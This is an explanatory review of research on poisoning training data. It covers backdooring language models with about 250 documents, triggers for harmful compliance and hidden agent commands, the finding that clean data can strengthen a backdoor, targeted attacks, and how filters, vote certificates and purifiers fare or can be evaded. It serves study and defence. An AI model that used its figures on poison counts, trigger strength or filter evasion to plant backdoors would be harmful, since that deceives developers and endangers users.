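In a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents, about 250, could backdoor language models. They also tested this finding outside their main experiment. In one test, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.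 In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Some backdoors require more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden commands to other software, reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

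These results fit the theorem. A model with a hidden backdoor handles ordinary text almost as well as a clean model, so the clean gradient at its weights, and therefore τ, should be close to zero. A model that has lost 20 points of accuracy fits the clean data badly, so the poison has to offset a large gradient. The theorem allows a backdoor at a very small poisoning ratio, but it does not explain why the number of poisoned examples needed should stay nearly constant. It also describes weights at which training can settle, whereas large language models usually stop training before they reach such a point.

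A backdoor attacker who poisons a smaller share of the data may need a stronger trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how much stronger for a simplified classifier. If the model's features are fixed, cutting the poisoned share 100-fold requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times stronger. Feature learning also reduced the required strength in experiments with small image datasets. The worked example had a similar trade-off, since fewer poisoned points had to lie farther out, but the trade-off is much more favourable to the attacker when the network learns features.

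Attacks that shift a model's preferences without a trigger look more like general damage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added slanted public comments to the training text of a model with 65 million weights. The clean model preferred the favoured option 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when poison made up 0.001% of the text, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The number of comments presumably rose with their share, so these results cannot separate the effect of one from the other. Later instruction training removed more than half of the largest shift.

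### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can do harm. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

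Extra training steps did not explain the change, since training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. The likely explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model with two possible cues for German, the number task and the name. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not the cue. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

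L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants. With the paper's illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength L of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. L cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so the attacker still needs enough poisoned examples. In the experiment, the backdoor began to appear at about 500 poisoned lists.

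The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on 500 MNIST digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. They then put the patch on other digits, which had never been poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of these as 7s. The rate rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

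In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, Clarke and colleagues found that the German backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. This is consistent with the proof that a larger ratio can only help the attacker, because in the proof the attacker chooses what to add and can include clean examples. Someone who controlled all 30,000 lists could make 70% of them clean. Clarke and colleagues instead varied the mixture of two fixed kinds of data, and the theorem does not imply that more of one particular kind of poison is always better.

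It is unclear how common the effect is outside such experiments. Besides the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models fine-tuned on data that the researchers constructed themselves, and the paper cites other studies in which clean data weakened poison or made no difference. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

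### Some targets are much easier than others

For a targeted attack, the choice of target can matter more than the amount of poison. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, including Yu, 2026; titled *Not All Samples Are Equal* in 2025) tests an attack that alters 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that ResNet-18 gives one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. Across 100 pictures of planes and all nine wrong labels, the average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked in every trial for 58.67% of the picture-label combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

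To predict which images would be hard to poison, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each test image received its correct label during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the plane images labelled correctly most often, compared with 93.83% on those labelled correctly least often. Part of this gap may be trivial, because some attacks would count as successes without any poison. The clean model already chose the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label studied across all classes.

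In a smaller test with ten hard and ten easy images, the attack reached a 70% success rate on the easy images by altering 0.1% of the training data. Reaching 70% on the hard images required altering 1.5%, or 15 times as much, and altering 5% raised the rate only to 72.5%.

For each image, Xu and colleagues also found a small change to the clean weights that would produce the desired mistake, then calculated the reachability threshold, τ, for the altered model. For planes, τ averaged about 0.002, more than 100 times lower than the ten-class bound for the ResNet-18 model that had lost 21.69 points. A single mistake requires only a slight departure from the clean model, so the theorem rules out very little. τ also did not always predict which wrong label would be easier to induce. In two of the ten classes, the easier label had the higher average τ.

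Predicting vulnerability from clean training also failed on TinyImageNet. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 65.6% of the time on the images predicted to be hardest to poison and 25% of the time on those predicted to be easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the model's behaviour during training to be informative.

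## What filters, certificates and purification guarantee

No defence that the Waterloo group tested gave both strong protection and full accuracy. On a small MNIST network, the best filter left more than half of the damage from the Gradient Canceling attack in place. A certified defence provably limited the damage that poisoned data could do, but it lowered that network's accuracy more than the attack did. Purification, which cleans images before a model uses them, was good at removing the protective noise that artists and photographers add, but it was a poor defence against adversarial examples.

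### Scoring suspicious examples

Data sanitization means removing suspicious examples before or during training. The developer needs a way to score how suspicious each example is, and Lu and colleagues tried three in 2022.

The loss filter removes the examples that the trained model fits worst. It works against crude mislabelling because a picture of a cat marked "truck" usually has a high loss. TGDA leaves the labels correct, and its images can look much like real ones, so their loss may not be unusually high.

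The influence filter relies on an estimate of how far the weights would move if the developer left an example out and trained again:

Δw ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the example, ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of its loss at the trained weights, and n is the number of training examples. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An example has high influence if its gradient is large or points in a direction where the loss is nearly flat, because a small push in that direction moves the weights a long way.

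Sever, a method that Kamath and five colleagues published in 2019, compares the gradients of all the examples. It subtracts the average gradient ḡ from each one, finds the direction v along which the results vary most, and scores each example by how far out it lies:

score(z) = ((∇ℓ(z) − ḡ) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. This can defend against Gradient Canceling because its poison must cancel the clean gradient. At ε = 3%, the average poisoned gradient must be about 33 times as large as the average clean one. A few examples with large gradients in a common direction will get high scores.

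The same reasoning suggests that Sever will struggle at ε = 1, where the two averages are equal in size and the poison no longer stands out. Poison that has done little damage is also hard to spot, because the average clean gradient is then close to zero, and even 33 times that may look ordinary.

### How the filters performed

Lu and colleagues tested the filters on MNIST, first against TGDA and a year later against Gradient Canceling. These are the accuracy drops for the small convolutional network at ε = 3%, in percentage points:

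| Attack | No filter | Loss filter | Influence filter | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Gradient Canceling, no limit on pixel values | 9.55 | not reported | 8.57 | 5.55 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixel values in range | 5.87 | not reported | 5.56 | 4.36 |

Lu and colleagues say that Sever significantly reduces TGDA's effectiveness. That is fair for logistic regression, where Sever reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.79 points to 2.13, but it overstates the effect on the convolutional network, where errors on the 10,000 test images fell only from 198 to 185.

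Sever did better against Gradient Canceling, removing 42% of the damage when the attacker could use any pixel values and 26% when the poison stayed within the normal range. Poison within that range does less harm but is harder to filter out. If a developer enforces the range and also uses Sever, accuracy drops by 4.36 points instead of 9.55, and most of that improvement comes from the range limit. Even then, the network makes about six times as many errors as it would after clean training.

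Sever became less useful as the amount of poison grew, as expected from the gradient argument. Lu and colleagues found that it recovered 4.00 points at ε = 3%, 3.55 at 10% and 2.75 at 100%, where the network still lost 21.05 points.

Lu and colleagues also tried MaxUp, a training method that makes randomly altered copies of each image and minimises the loss on the worst copy. MaxUp can help against adversarial examples, but it reduced Gradient Canceling's damage only from 9.55 points to 9.39 and did nothing against TGDA. They think this is partly because the poisoner, unlike someone making adversarial examples, has already planned for retraining.

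These tests probably overstate how well the filters work. The developer removed about as many examples as the attacker had added, which in practice would require knowing the poisoning ratio. The attackers also did not try to evade Sever. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do so by limiting how much the poisoned gradients stand out along Sever's main direction, but did not build such an attack.

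### Inspection by eye

A person inspecting the data would reject the noise that Gradient Canceling produced in the 2024 experiments but would probably accept TGDA's more realistic digits.

With TGDA, at least, a poisoner did not have to sacrifice damage to make the poisoned images look normal. Before the attack, Lu and colleagues trained the network that generates the poison to reproduce real digits. When they skipped this step, the poisoned digits looked different from real ones and did less harm. The convolutional network's accuracy drop shrank from 1.11 points to 0.41, and the three-layer network's from 1.50 to 0.57.

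A curator may also look for the wrong thing. Someone checking a dataset for copies of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* would not find the disguised images that Lu used to make a generator reproduce the painting. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a language model misaligned.

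### How a vote can certify a prediction

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, limits the damage from poisoning without identifying the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into k parts using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's own content, so adding one example never moves another. They then train a separate classifier on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance. The classifiers vote on each new image, and DPA outputs the label with the most votes.

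A poisoned example ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one classifier. The worst that classifier can do is switch its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the attacker adds r examples, the lead narrows by at most 2r. The winning label is therefore safe if

n₁ − n₂ > 2r

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the top two labels. Suppose 1,000 of 1,200 classifiers vote "7" and 150 vote "1", with the rest scattered. The lead is 850, so 424 poisoned examples could not change the result, whatever they looked like and however much the attacker knew.

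The argument also applies to data that may already contain poison. If the winning label leads by more than 2r votes, training on the clean data alone would have given the same label. The proof applies to one input at a time, so it covers targeted attacks, and it covers backdoors if the vote on the input with the trigger has a large enough lead. But the developer has to assume that no more than r examples are poisoned, and a certified label can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to poison.

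DPA can also handle only a limited amount of poison. The lead can never exceed k, so r must be less than k/2 even if the vote is unanimous. With N clean examples and r = εN, the average part must therefore contain fewer than 1/(2ε) clean examples. That is fewer than 63 images at ε = 0.8%, and fewer than 17 at ε = 3%, the ratio in most of the Waterloo experiments. For a ten-class task like CIFAR-10, each classifier at the 3% ratio would have to learn from fewer than two clean pictures per class on average. Collecting a larger dataset would not help, because the limit depends only on ε.

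Certification scales better when the attacker has a fixed number of examples. Certifying a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to backdoor language models, would take more than 500 models regardless of how much clean text there was, so each model would get more clean text as the dataset grew. But developers would have to train all of those language models separately, and there is no simple way to take a vote on free-form text.

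### What the certificate cost

Lu and colleagues tested DPA against Gradient Canceling on MNIST at ε = 0.8%. They report that DPA with 1,200 parts reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 2.77 points to 1.66. But the two drops start from different baselines. Each classifier in the vote learned from only a small slice of the data, so accuracy without poison had already fallen from 99.13% to 95.53%.

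The 1.66 points must be a fall from 95.53%. If it were a fall from 99.13%, the poisoned classifiers would score 97.47%, well above what they scored when trained on clean data. Subtracting each drop from its own baseline gives the accuracy that a user would actually get:

| Classifier | Undefended, clean | Undefended, poisoned | DPA, clean | DPA, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
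| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

Under this attack, both neural networks were about 2.5 points less accurate with the defence than without it. Only logistic regression benefited, because it lost little accuracy from splitting the data and the attack hurt it most. Splitting the data into 3,000 parts instead of 1,200 made the accuracy drops from poison slightly smaller, but all three defended classifiers ended up less accurate.

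Lu and colleagues could certify 47.22% of the test images for the convolutional network with 1,200 parts, and 50.01% with 3,000 parts. For the other half, DPA offers no proof that an attacker with the same number of examples couldn't change the label. The 93.87% in the table is the defended network's score against one attack, which was apparently designed for an ordinary classifier. Poison designed for DPA's vote might do more harm.

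The proof is sound, but the guarantee's value depends on which attack the developer is worried about. The defence lowers the neural networks' accuracy more than Gradient Canceling would at ε = 0.8%. It makes more sense against a targeted attack, because it protects each certified image individually, while an undefended model gives no such guarantee for any image. Lu and colleagues tested a 2021 method on small classifiers, and newer certificates may offer a better trade-off between accuracy and protection.

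### Removing protective noise

With unlearnable examples, the data's owner poisons the data, and the developer wants to undo the poisoning. Wang, Lu and colleagues, including Kamath and Yu, found in *BridgePure* (2025) that this is often possible.

On CIFAR-10, nine kinds of protection lowered test accuracy from 94.01% to between 9.51% and 23.79%. Purifying the protected images brought it back to between 92.91% and 93.93%. Purification used 4,000 unprotected images of the same kind and required access to the protection tool. With only 500 images, it still restored accuracy to at least 93.31% for seven of the nine. On photographs of 100 people's faces, protection cut accuracy from 87.84% to 3.24% or less, and purification restored it to about 87.5%.

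Wang and colleagues also tested Glaze and Mist, two tools meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style, with a painter who had agreed to the experiment. Five or ten unprotected paintings were enough to undo the protection, so these tools may do little for artists whose unprotected work is already online.

The result is less helpful to a developer facing a hostile poisoner. Wang and colleagues could run the protection tool on their own images and compare them before and after, but an attacker is unlikely to let the developer do the same.

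### Cleaning inputs with diffusion models

Developers can also use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to remove tampering from each incoming image before giving it to a trained classifier. This defends against adversarial examples but does not repair weights that poisoned data has already damaged.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that earlier tests had overstated the strength of purification. In corrected tests, existing kinds of attack reduced robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly, to below 17.19%. A new attack reduced it to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies of each image helped against the existing attacks but did not stop the new one.

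Kassis and colleagues did not test the versions of diffusion-based cleaning that come with certificates. They say these guarantees hold only for small changes to an image and require thousands of random samples per input. An attacker can make a larger change that the certificate doesn't cover and people still don't notice. As with DPA, a correct proof may not cover the attacks a developer cares about.

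In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) reply by running the *DiffBreak* attack on CIFAR-10 against two standard purifiers, which both scored 0%, and a new method of their own, which scored 90.1%. The difference is impressive, but the test used only 64 images, over three trials. An earlier defence by the same researchers scored 85.41%, which is only about three images fewer. The version that scored 90.1% also includes a model trained on examples of attacks, so it may do worse against an attack unlike those examples.

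Wesego and Rooshenas checked that their defence was not just hiding the gradients an attacker needs, and robustness to other attacks fell only slightly when they removed the step most likely to hide them. However, they tested only known attacks and did not prove that the defence resists new ones. Purifiers may also share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that attacks built against one purifier often defeated others, though they did not test TARO.
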